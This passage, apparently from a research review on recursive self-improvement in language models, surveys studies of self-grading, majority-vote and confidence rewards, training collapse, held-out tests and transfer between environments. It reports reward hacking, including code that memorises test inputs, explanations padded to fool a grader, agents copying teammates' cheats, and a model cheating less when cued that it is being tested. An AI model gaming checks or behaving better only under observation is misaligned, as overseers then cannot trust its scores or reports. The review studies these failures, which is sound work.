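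On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every model size. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds nothing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate this explanation in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could recognise a fact before they could state it, and recognition lasted better when they were later trained on other material. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real data such as basketball scores. So there is a gap for facts, but mainly for those a model has seen only a few times. Filtering can use this gap only if the model's attempts include the right answer.

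Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the facts partway through. The models then gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Such a model would be poor at grading answers about anything that changes, because nothing in its training showed that the old answer had become wrong.

The gains from repeated self-grading faded quickly. Song and colleagues put models of 7 to 72 billion parameters through several rounds of answering, filtering and retraining, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It did not take noticeably longer to close in the larger models. As in some of the RLVR experiments, the models became more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts. Some of the smaller models' first-round improvement came from learning to format answers as the benchmark required.

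Later work also finds a size threshold. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with at least 12 billion parameters can come closer to the results of training with true answers. By grading its own work, a model with 4 billion parameters improved at logic puzzles about two or three people who each always lie or always tell the truth, but it could not progress to puzzles about six to eight people this way. Other researchers have reported self-improvement in models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the model family.

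*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to produce better answers did not make it better at checking them, even on the same task. This is more of a problem for recursion, because if a model's answers improve and its checking doesn't, the checking can add less and less. Training models to check answers did also improve the answers they produced, but then something has to grade the checking.

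### Rewarding confidence and agreement

In these experiments the model reads an answer and judges it. Intrinsic rewards instead use statistics of the model's own output. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) divides them into two classes. Certainty-based rewards measure how strongly the model favours the words it writes. One of them, self-certainty, is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next words instead of spreading it over the whole vocabulary. Ensemble-based rewards measure agreement between attempts. In majority voting, the model answers a question many times, and its most common answer serves as the answer key.

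Both kinds did surprisingly well in 2025. In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 7,500 mathematics problems, using an answer key, voting or self-certainty. They then tested it on mathematics and programming, which was not part of the training. The table gives its scores in per cent.

| Training reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
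|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Voting | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Voting did as well as the answer key in mathematics, and self-certainty came close. Self-certainty did better on both programming tests, perhaps because it rewards the whole chain of reasoning and not just the final answer. A smaller model rose from 0.2 to 71.1 per cent on the school problems, but much of that rise probably came from learning to give an intelligible answer, since the model had at first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

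*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used majority voting to train a 7-billion-parameter model, then tested it on competition problems outside the training material. At its best, the model's average score was about twice that of the original. On two of the three training sets, training with voting did as well as training with the answer key. On the hardest set, DAPO, with about 17,000 problems, the score peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about three quarters of the final score from training with the answer key, then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

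That behaviour earns the maximum reward, because if every attempt at every problem ends in the same answer, every attempt agrees with the majority. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping training at the peak, by using fixed labels from a single round of voting by the original model, or by training on only the easiest third of the problems. However, finding the peak required a small set of problems with known answers, and fixed labels can't improve as the model does.

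Voting can work even when the majority is often wrong, because wrong answers that differ from the majority's still correctly get no reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe an experiment in which only 37 per cent of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were. Suppose the answer to a problem is 204, and 16 attempts produce 210 three times and 13 other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 210, so three attempts get a reward they don't deserve, while the other 13 correctly get nothing.

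Another reason for caution about the 2025 results is that Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score on a popular benchmark rises by 21.4 points when it trains on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when it trains on correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, and researchers disagree about why they help. One possible explanation is that the model saw the benchmark in its initial training. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems, compared with about 4 per cent for a similar Llama model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models.

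Zhao and colleagues also report gains with Llama and OLMo models, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen. But training may be stable less often with other models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), voting stayed stable only when a mathematics-specialised Qwen model trained on mathematics. It failed for a general Qwen model on science and for a Llama model on mathematics. Self-certainty failed even in the first case, after about 200 updates.

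### How training sharpens a model's answers

He and colleagues prove how majority voting affects training on a single problem. They assume the usual setup, in which training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current model. For a fixed reward, the ideal update multiplies the probability of every attempt that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

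Suppose the multiplier is 2, and the model answers 210 on 40 per cent of attempts and 204, the right answer, on 35 per cent. The odds of 210 double each time:

| Ideal updates | Wrong answer, 210 | Right answer, 204 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% |

Real training covers only part of this distance in each update, but the model still ends up answering 210 every time. If 204 had started with the small lead, the same process would have made the model reliably right. He et al. call this sharpening, because it concentrates the model's answers on whichever was already most common. They extend the argument to rewards based on certainty.

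The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each update makes it more common. The researchers checked both assumptions in experiments, but making these assumptions already assumes most of the conclusion. The theorem also treats each problem separately, although the same network is trained on all of them.

The account holds up well for single problems. He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, using a certainty-based reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer became more probable, but its correctness didn't change. On two others the answer changed from wrong to right, and on one it changed from right to wrong.

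On the full DAPO collection, the same model at first improved at least as fast as it did with an answer key. Then its true accuracy fell while its reward for agreeing with itself kept rising. In one such run, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates. He et al. tried five intrinsic rewards and tuned four training settings, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after roughly 1,000 updates, or about four passes through the problems.

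The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding an answer's total probability produced answers that were far too short, because each extra word multiplies the total by a number below one. Rewarding low entropy, or little uncertainty about the next word, produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more gradually with voting and self-certainty rewards.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides more direct evidence that wrong votes cause the decline. It compared ordinary voting with a version that left out every wrong majority answer, using an answer key to identify them. Training stayed stable when these answers were left out. With ordinary voting, the majority answers became less accurate before performance dropped sharply.

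A flat or rising average can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7 per cent, while their average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### Errors that cancel and errors that accumulate

Sharpening one problem at a time can't be the full explanation. He and colleagues also trained a model on six problems, one at a time, on which it mostly rewarded wrong attempts. Its answers to two unrelated problems still changed from wrong to right.

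Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. Each update adds together adjustments from a batch of problems, all to the same weights. At normal batch sizes, a problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct rewards on different problems tend to push the weights in a common direction, while wrong ones push in scattered directions and largely cancel out.

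The researchers measured this on five models. Within the margin of error, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from an answer key. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still favoured the right answer on 82 per cent of them. Reversing a random 30 per cent of correct labels did not change the direction of training, but reversing the same share by a common rule based on length ruined it. As in the first worked example, repeated errors did more damage than random ones.

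So a model can learn something from its own votes that it did not already favour on a particular problem. Wilson and colleagues limit their claim to the direction of individual updates, and the model trained with an answer key still performed better in the end.

Training can itself create shared errors. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models a network with a slight bias towards some answer on all problems. With N problems in the training set, each gets only 1/N of the practice, so the network takes longer to settle on an answer to any one of them as the set grows. Practice on any problem strengthens the bias, so the bias grows just as fast in a larger set. In a small set, the individual answers settle before the bias can change them, but in a large set the bias has time to become strong enough to determine them.

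Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems, above which the model collapses:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial bias, λ is how strongly the bias affects each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If λ doubles, the critical number falls to about a quarter. Simulation results closely matched the formula. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made the network collapse again. However, predictions made from the network's initial state underestimated the risk of collapse. Ding did not test the formula on a full-sized language model.

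The theory does fit an exception that He and colleagues found. They ran 600 training updates on problem sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Training on a set of 32 improved the model's scores on other competition problems even when nearly all the majority answers in the set were wrong.

One practical use is to let a model practise on the unlabelled questions it is about to answer. With 40 problems from a mathematics competition, this improved its scores without a collapse. Such gains are useful but limited to a small set of questions, whereas the argument for general intelligence depends on improvement accumulating over a very large number of tasks.

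Across seven models, those that lasted longest under voting before collapsing also tended to gain the most from later training with an answer key. The voting test could therefore help predict those gains, and it needed less than a fifth as much generated text as the full training runs. He and colleagues argue that the limit comes mainly from what a model knows beforehand. This result supports their view, as does the finding that clever engineering only delayed the collapse.

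### When checking is easier than solving

He and colleagues got better results with a task whose answers are easy to check. In the number game Countdown, a player must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 25 from 3, 4 and 7. Finding 3 × 7 + 4 takes trial and error, but checking it is quick. They trained two small models on 4,000 such puzzles and used each model's grading of its own answers as the reward.

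After about 200 updates the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the models had learned to give wrong answers that the grader would pass. Accuracy then recovered, and the models' true scores continued to rise. Both models did better when rewarded by the grader than when rewarded for low entropy. A version already trained to follow instructions started above 60 per cent and finished above 80.

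He and colleagues class this as an external reward because arithmetic settles whether an answer is correct. But the model still had to do the arithmetic, so it was grading itself in the ordinary sense. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it suggests that self-grading can keep working for longer when the model checks its answer with a separate, easier calculation instead of measuring how confident it was in that answer.

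Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) draw a similar lesson in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They rank formal checkers, such as Lean, as the most reliable graders, followed by tests that run a program, then learned judges (models that grade other work), and finally a model's confidence and agreement with itself. The ranking by coverage is roughly the reverse, because almost any output has a confidence score and very few have a formal proof.

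According to Chen and colleagues, the strongest examples of self-improvement use graders near the top of the ranking. They present this as a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. As with verifier's law, the pattern may exist partly because researchers concentrate on tasks with good graders. The Countdown result is also hard to place in the ranking, because the same model can grade sums fairly well but essays badly.

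The survey bases the bottom of its ranking partly on an experiment in *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025). Three small commercial models revised their own answers for ten rounds, in 144 sequences covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half the sequences included one outside check in the third round. In the half without a check, the amount of text that changed between rounds fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The fall ranged from 37 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku.

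Chen and colleagues read the fall in rewriting as a direct measurement of how self-assessment stalls, but it is weak evidence of that. A model with a correct answer ought to stop changing it, and the models were told not to add new information. The outside check increased rewriting by 28 per cent, but that doesn't show the answers improved. Accuracy is more useful evidence, and on arithmetic and code it stayed flat or fell slightly over the rounds without a check. DeVilling did not retrain the models, so the study shows the limits of repeated revision by small, now rather old models, but not what training would do.

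### How much outside checking is enough

In its strongest form, the second premise says that a model can keep improving when its only reward is its own confidence or the agreement among its answers. That looks wrong for the models researchers have tested. These rewards can bring out ability a model already has, sometimes almost as well as an answer key does, but they have not supported continued improvement over a large set of tasks.

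It is much more plausible that a model can do most of its own grading if it can carry out a check that is easier than the task, or if something outside the model occasionally corrects it. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that rewarded a majority answer only if it also passed a proof check in Lean. Its average score across nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training with the true answers. In another study, correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

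Nobody has established how little outside checking would be enough in general. Chen and colleagues point out that a practical system can still use some, so the collapse of fully closed training does not rule out a system that rarely needs people. The experiments also seldom used models above 32 billion parameters. The trend in the relative gap suggests that larger models may well check their own work better, but Song and colleagues found that repeated self-grading did not keep helping larger models for longer.

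Recursive self-improvement requires a grader that stays useful as the model improves. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this without changing, as long as the formal statements are right. In a field without such a checker, the model would also have to become a better judge, and the evidence so far suggests that this does not happen automatically as it gets better at the work.

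## Telling a higher score from a better skill

A grader that makes few mistakes at the start of training can make many by the end. The model's answers change as it learns, and training reinforces any answer that scores well, including wrong answers that the grader accepts. The result is reward hacking, in which the model's score rises without its skill improving.

### How the gap opens

Suppose a model writes programs that must pass a set of tests. On 99 per cent of attempts it tries to solve the problem, and half of these attempts pass. On the other 1 per cent it uses a shortcut that always passes the tests without solving the problem. Someone who checked 100 passing programs would find only about two that used the shortcut.

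Now suppose the model repeatedly learns to imitate its passing attempts. Every shortcut survives each round but only half of the honest attempts do, so the odds of a shortcut double each time:

| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut | Programs that pass | Programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% | 38% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 4% |

The pass rate alone looks like steady progress. The example assumes that honest attempts don't improve. If they did, the shortcut would have less of an advantage, and if they all passed, it would have none. Shortcuts therefore have the largest advantage on tasks that a model can't yet do, which are the ones trainers most want it to improve on.

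The shortcut also works only if the tests make the same mistake every time. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, as they did when models graded their own work.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model against flawed graders while an exact grader scored the same answers, so that they could see a gap develop between the two scores. The model had to name the features of a request that had made a computer system allow or block an action. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered.

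One flawed grader checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, but not whether all of them were needed. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. Its score from the flawed grader reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against the exact grader raised the true score to 0.87.

Other flaws had different effects. A grader that checked only the words "allow" or "block" soon gave every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of 150 updates. An AI judge that mostly ranked the explanations correctly did no harm. The models were small and the task was narrow, but the padding grader lowered the true score by varying amounts in all ten further runs.

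A score can also rise by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, consider a system that tries 99 changes to itself, none of which affects its skill, and adopts each one that beats the best score so far. On average it adopts about four, and its final score is 2.5 standard deviations too high. On a 400-question test, that is a false gain of about 6 points for a system whose true accuracy is 50 per cent. The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, but real changes tested on the same questions share some of their errors, which would reduce the false gain.

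### Held-out tests

Training records alone can't reveal these problems because, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, they don't separate correct answers from wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The simplest outside check is a set of tests not used in training or in choosing the final system.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to a complete operating system. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked but never saw a second set. For a database, the visible tests tried each command separately, while the hidden ones combined several commands in one query. The written instructions required commands to work both separately and in combination. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

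Nearly every agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of memorised test inputs. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close them.

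*SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent may build every feature in good faith and still fail to make them work together. In both cases, the visible score overstates what the program can do.

A flawed grader can inflate a model's score without damaging its skill. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly a hundred extra ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. About half of the programs they wrongly rewarded contained real bugs, and the rest failed the extra tests for other reasons. But the two versions of the main model scored only 0.20 points apart on held-out problems.

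The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and these errors did not become more common over 400 updates, or when Zhang trained for twice as long. Apparently none of these errors had the advantage of the shortcut in the table. The study did not test stronger models, which might still find a shortcut that does.

### Human review of passing work

Held-out tests can only catch problems that someone thought to test for. People can notice other problems, such as a change that works but makes a program harder to maintain.

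SWE-bench is a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects. An AI writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) to fix an issue, and the grader runs the project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether the projects would accept the patches that pass. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues in three projects, without being told which patches came from AI.

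The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure, so a rate of 34 per cent would become an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

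The difference greatly affects estimates of what models can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic grader, but on tasks of about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are rough because few SWE-bench tasks take long enough to measure them well.

The study shows that a patch can pass its tests and still be rejected by maintainers, so reporting only test results may greatly overstate progress. A rejected patch isn't necessarily broken, since maintainers also care about style and upkeep. The models, which came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, also had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human programmer would. The study doesn't show that training on tests caused the gap between passing tests and being accepted.

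Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the problems audited in this human-checked version of the benchmark had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

### A second grader

Human review is slow, so researchers often check one automatic grader with another. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared how AI patches and the projects' own fixes behaved on the same inputs. When Claude Sonnet 4 searched for weaknesses, the tests for 22.4 per cent of 49 SWE-bench tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the project's fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 57.8 per cent. Many of the differences appeared only on inputs that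 the issue did not mention, so not all the patches were wrong.

Rajan also examined solutions used to train an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests. Of 873 that differed from the real fix, an AI reviewer judged 6.9 per cent wrong.

Rajan's search results are a particular problem for recursion, because tests good enough for one version of a system may not be good enough for the next. These results don't conflict with the smaller gaps that *SpecBench* found in stronger models. Rajan asked models to look for weaknesses, while the *SpecBench* agents were trying to build programs, and a model that can do a task has less need for a shortcut.

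A second grader is also useful when AI models do the marking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared marks from the training grader with those from a separate panel. When the training grader was weak, its marks rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. A stronger training grader reduced the problem but did not remove it.

This works only if the two graders make different mistakes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment in which a model went from approving 72 per cent of its own answers to approving 94 per cent, while their accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

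### Cheating by current models

Some of the newest models rarely cheat in tests designed to catch cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports how agents behaved in 25 scenarios run by the AI safety company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 per cent of the time. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a capable model need not cheat often.

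A model may behave better when there are signs that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum writer peralice added a line to one scenario saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely changed. The work covers only that scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, low cheating rates in obvious tests may be poor evidence of how models behave during ordinary work.

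Tests of single agents can also miss what happens in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models, with the design and predictions of each recorded in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

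When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence explaining that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

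Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected nearly all of them, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

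In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of agents that cheated after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent.

These rates come from problems that an honest agent could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates also varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The experiments did not involve retraining any model, so they don't show whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if the next version were trained on them.

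### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Better tests can catch more bad changes, but their guarantees have a mathematical limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. The paper proves that if the gate always reaches a decision and the proposed system can be any program, the gate must reject some true improvements, accept some changes that are not improvements, or both.

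Their proof uses a very simple measure of performance. A program scores 1 if it prints 1 when run on a fixed input, and 0 if it prints anything else or never finishes. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Let the current program be one that prints 0. Its score is 0, so any program that prints 1 is an improvement.
2. Write a candidate program that begins by running the gate on itself. A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.
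3. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate prints 0. If the gate rejects it, the candidate prints 1.
4. An accepting gate has therefore let through a program that is no better, and a rejecting gate has blocked a true improvement.

The theorem also holds for nearly any other measure of what a program does. It applies to a gate that makes random choices with a limited chance of error, because a computer could work through all the possible choices and turn it into an ordinary gate. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover human reviewers, because it applies only to automatic procedures.

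A gate that accepts only changes proven to be improvements will never accept a bad change if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must fail to accept infinitely many good ones.

They recover both halves by limiting the gate to a fixed number of candidates and each candidate to a fixed number of steps. The gate runs the candidates and chooses one that scores better than the current program. It always finishes and always correctly identifies which programs score better within the time limit. The trick candidate now fails with a score of 0, because running the gate takes longer than the candidate's time limit.

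However, a program that scores better within the time limit may be worse overall. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each make one task faster and break another. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Updates | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too slowly | Failed | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
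| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate correctly finds a higher measured score every time. By the end, the measured score equals the true score, but the system can do only half of what it could at the start. A test with a longer time limit would have shown the loss after the first update.

The impossibility theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that every automatic gate will misjudge some candidate, but not that such candidates are common or that training would find one. A neural network doesn't normally run its own grader before answering a question. A system could also improve with a gate that rejected many good changes, as long as the changes it accepted were good on balance. The theorem matters more for agents that rewrite their own code, because they may be able to read or predict the tests.

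The series of updates is a more practical warning because it needs no trick, and every real test has a limit on time or coverage. But the researchers chose the programs to produce the decline, so the result doesn't show how often real updates lose more than they gain.

### Testing the recursion itself

Even a real improvement in the final system does not show that it has become better at improving itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers test for this. In October 2026 they searched a large preprint server for papers on recursive self-improvement and found 173, of which 114 ran and evaluated an improvement process. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

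| Evidence in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used for development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in choosing the system | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| At least two complete runs of the process, with results checked outside it | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Old and new improvers compared from the same start with equal budgets | 4 of 26 (15%) |

The last row covers only the 26 papers that claimed a better improver, which is the part of the system that proposes changes. Its comparison is a swap test, in which researchers give the old and new improvers identical copies of a system and the same resources, then compare the systems they produce. In the machine shop, this would mean giving the old and new lathes identical blocks of metal.

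Without a swap test, researchers can mistake a better starting point for a better improver. Suppose any improver would add 10 points to system A and 80 to system B. If researchers test the old improver only on A and the new one only on B, the new one will look eight times as good, even if the two improvers are identical.

Of the 26 papers, 23 made some related comparison. Seven compared a process whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed fixed. This shows whether letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but not whether the later improver would do better than the original from the same starting point. In one of the four tests that did check this, from a project called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

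Some of the papers also show clear gaps between score and skill. A robotics system accepted only changes that passed several tests, yet it never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. One test counted a reach as successful once the robot entered a sphere around the target, and the system learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. A coding system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the tasks that guided its changes but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. The coding system did improve, but by much less than its score on the development tasks suggests.

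The counts probably make the field look better than it is. An AI assistant read the papers first, and a person independently checked a random sample of 30. When they disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the sampled papers that called their systems recursively self-improving, 45 per cent had properly separate evaluation and 14 per cent had repeated runs.

The search also missed similar work that doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". A system might have passed a test that its paper left out, and repeating a whole process can be expensive. But most of these papers provide evidence only about whether the final system got better, which is much less than the fourth premise requires.

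## Testing whether separately trained skills add up

The first two premises could hold for a thousand separate tasks without producing any general ability. The third premise is that the skills add up, and people who accept it can mean quite different things by it.

Suppose a woman passes a plumbing course and then an electrician's course. If she can still mend a tap afterwards, she has kept both skills. If she can also install an electric shower, which neither course covered, she has combined them. A builder with neither skill could get the same shower installed by hiring a plumber and an electrician and coordinating their work.

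Retention, combination and coordination need different tests. To test retention, researchers can train one model on several tasks and compare it on each task with a specialist trained only on that task. To test combination, they have to use tasks left out of training. For composition in particular, those tasks need to require two skills the model has already mastered separately, so that a missing skill can't explain a failure. To test coordination fairly, they need to compare the whole team with a single general model that has the same computing budget. It also matters who divides up the work, because if an engineer writes a new plan for every job, some of the team's generality comes from the engineer.

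### Training in one environment and testing in another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of two small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in each of five text-based environments, then tested every copy in all five. The table shows how many points the 7-billion-parameter model gained.

| Environment used for training | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
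|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Quiz with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game based on Minecraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household chores | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Skills carry over well within an environment but hardly between environments. After practising only the easier shopping tasks, the model scored 60.1 points higher on the harder ones. Training added an average of about 41 points in environments where the model had practised and 3.4 points in others.

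The averages hide some large effects in both directions. Practice with the search engine raised the shopping score by 18.5 points. The original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, but the trained one had learned to search for the important details. Practice in the grid world lowered the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on that list. In both cases the model carried over a habit, and the effect depended on whether the new environment rewarded it.

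The results were much better when the model could practise in a second environment after the first. A model that learned shopping and then crafting scored 82.5 on crafting, slightly above the crafting specialist's 80.9, and its shopping score only fell from 86.5 to 86.3. Xi and colleagues tried all 20 ordered pairs of the five environments. On average, the score in the first environment fell by about 2 points, and the worst fall was 9.3 points, in crafting after search training. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mixture of them, so even a small model can hold several skills at once.

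However, training in a second environment did little to improve scores in environments the model had not seen. Averaged over the 20 pairs, scores in the three remaining environments were 3.8 points above the original model's, compared with 3.4 points after training in only one. The models learned the skills they were trained on without becoming much more general. Each model trained in at most two environments, and the models were small even when the study appeared, so these results can't rule out a larger effect from training in more environments.

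*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, also found weak transfer. It compared 18 openly available models trained with reinforcement learning against their versions from before that training, on 16 benchmarks. On average, the trained models scored 2.87 points higher in the fields they had practised and 3.19 points lower elsewhere. Results again varied widely. One programming model gained 30.12 points in its own field and lost 23.31 outside it, while a model trained only on mathematics gained 5.1 points in that subject and 1.7 in other fields.

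The developers of these models had used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on subjects that depend more on knowledge and interpretation. Training in mathematics or programming improved performance in the other, but not in law, finance or medicine. Training in the knowledge-heavy subjects improved mathematics and programming, but the gains did not carry over reliably from one knowledge-heavy subject to another.

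This asymmetry counts against the argument about graded tasks, because skills in mathematics and programming, the easiest fields to grade, seem to transfer mainly to each other. The law and medicine benchmarks in this study also had answers that a program could mark, so these skills may transfer even less to tasks with no clear grade.

### Adding hundreds of environments

A defender of the third premise could reply that one or two environments are too few to produce generality, but that a model trained in enough of them would keep only the habits that work everywhere. *Agent World Model* and similar projects have tested this by generating large numbers of environments automatically.

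*Agent World Model* (2026) built 1,000 small environments out of programs and databases. Training on 10 of them made an agent considerably worse on outside tests, probably because it adapted too closely to those 10. Training on 100 improved the agent substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. This is roughly what the defender would predict, and it suggests that experiments with a handful of environments may understate what wide training can do.

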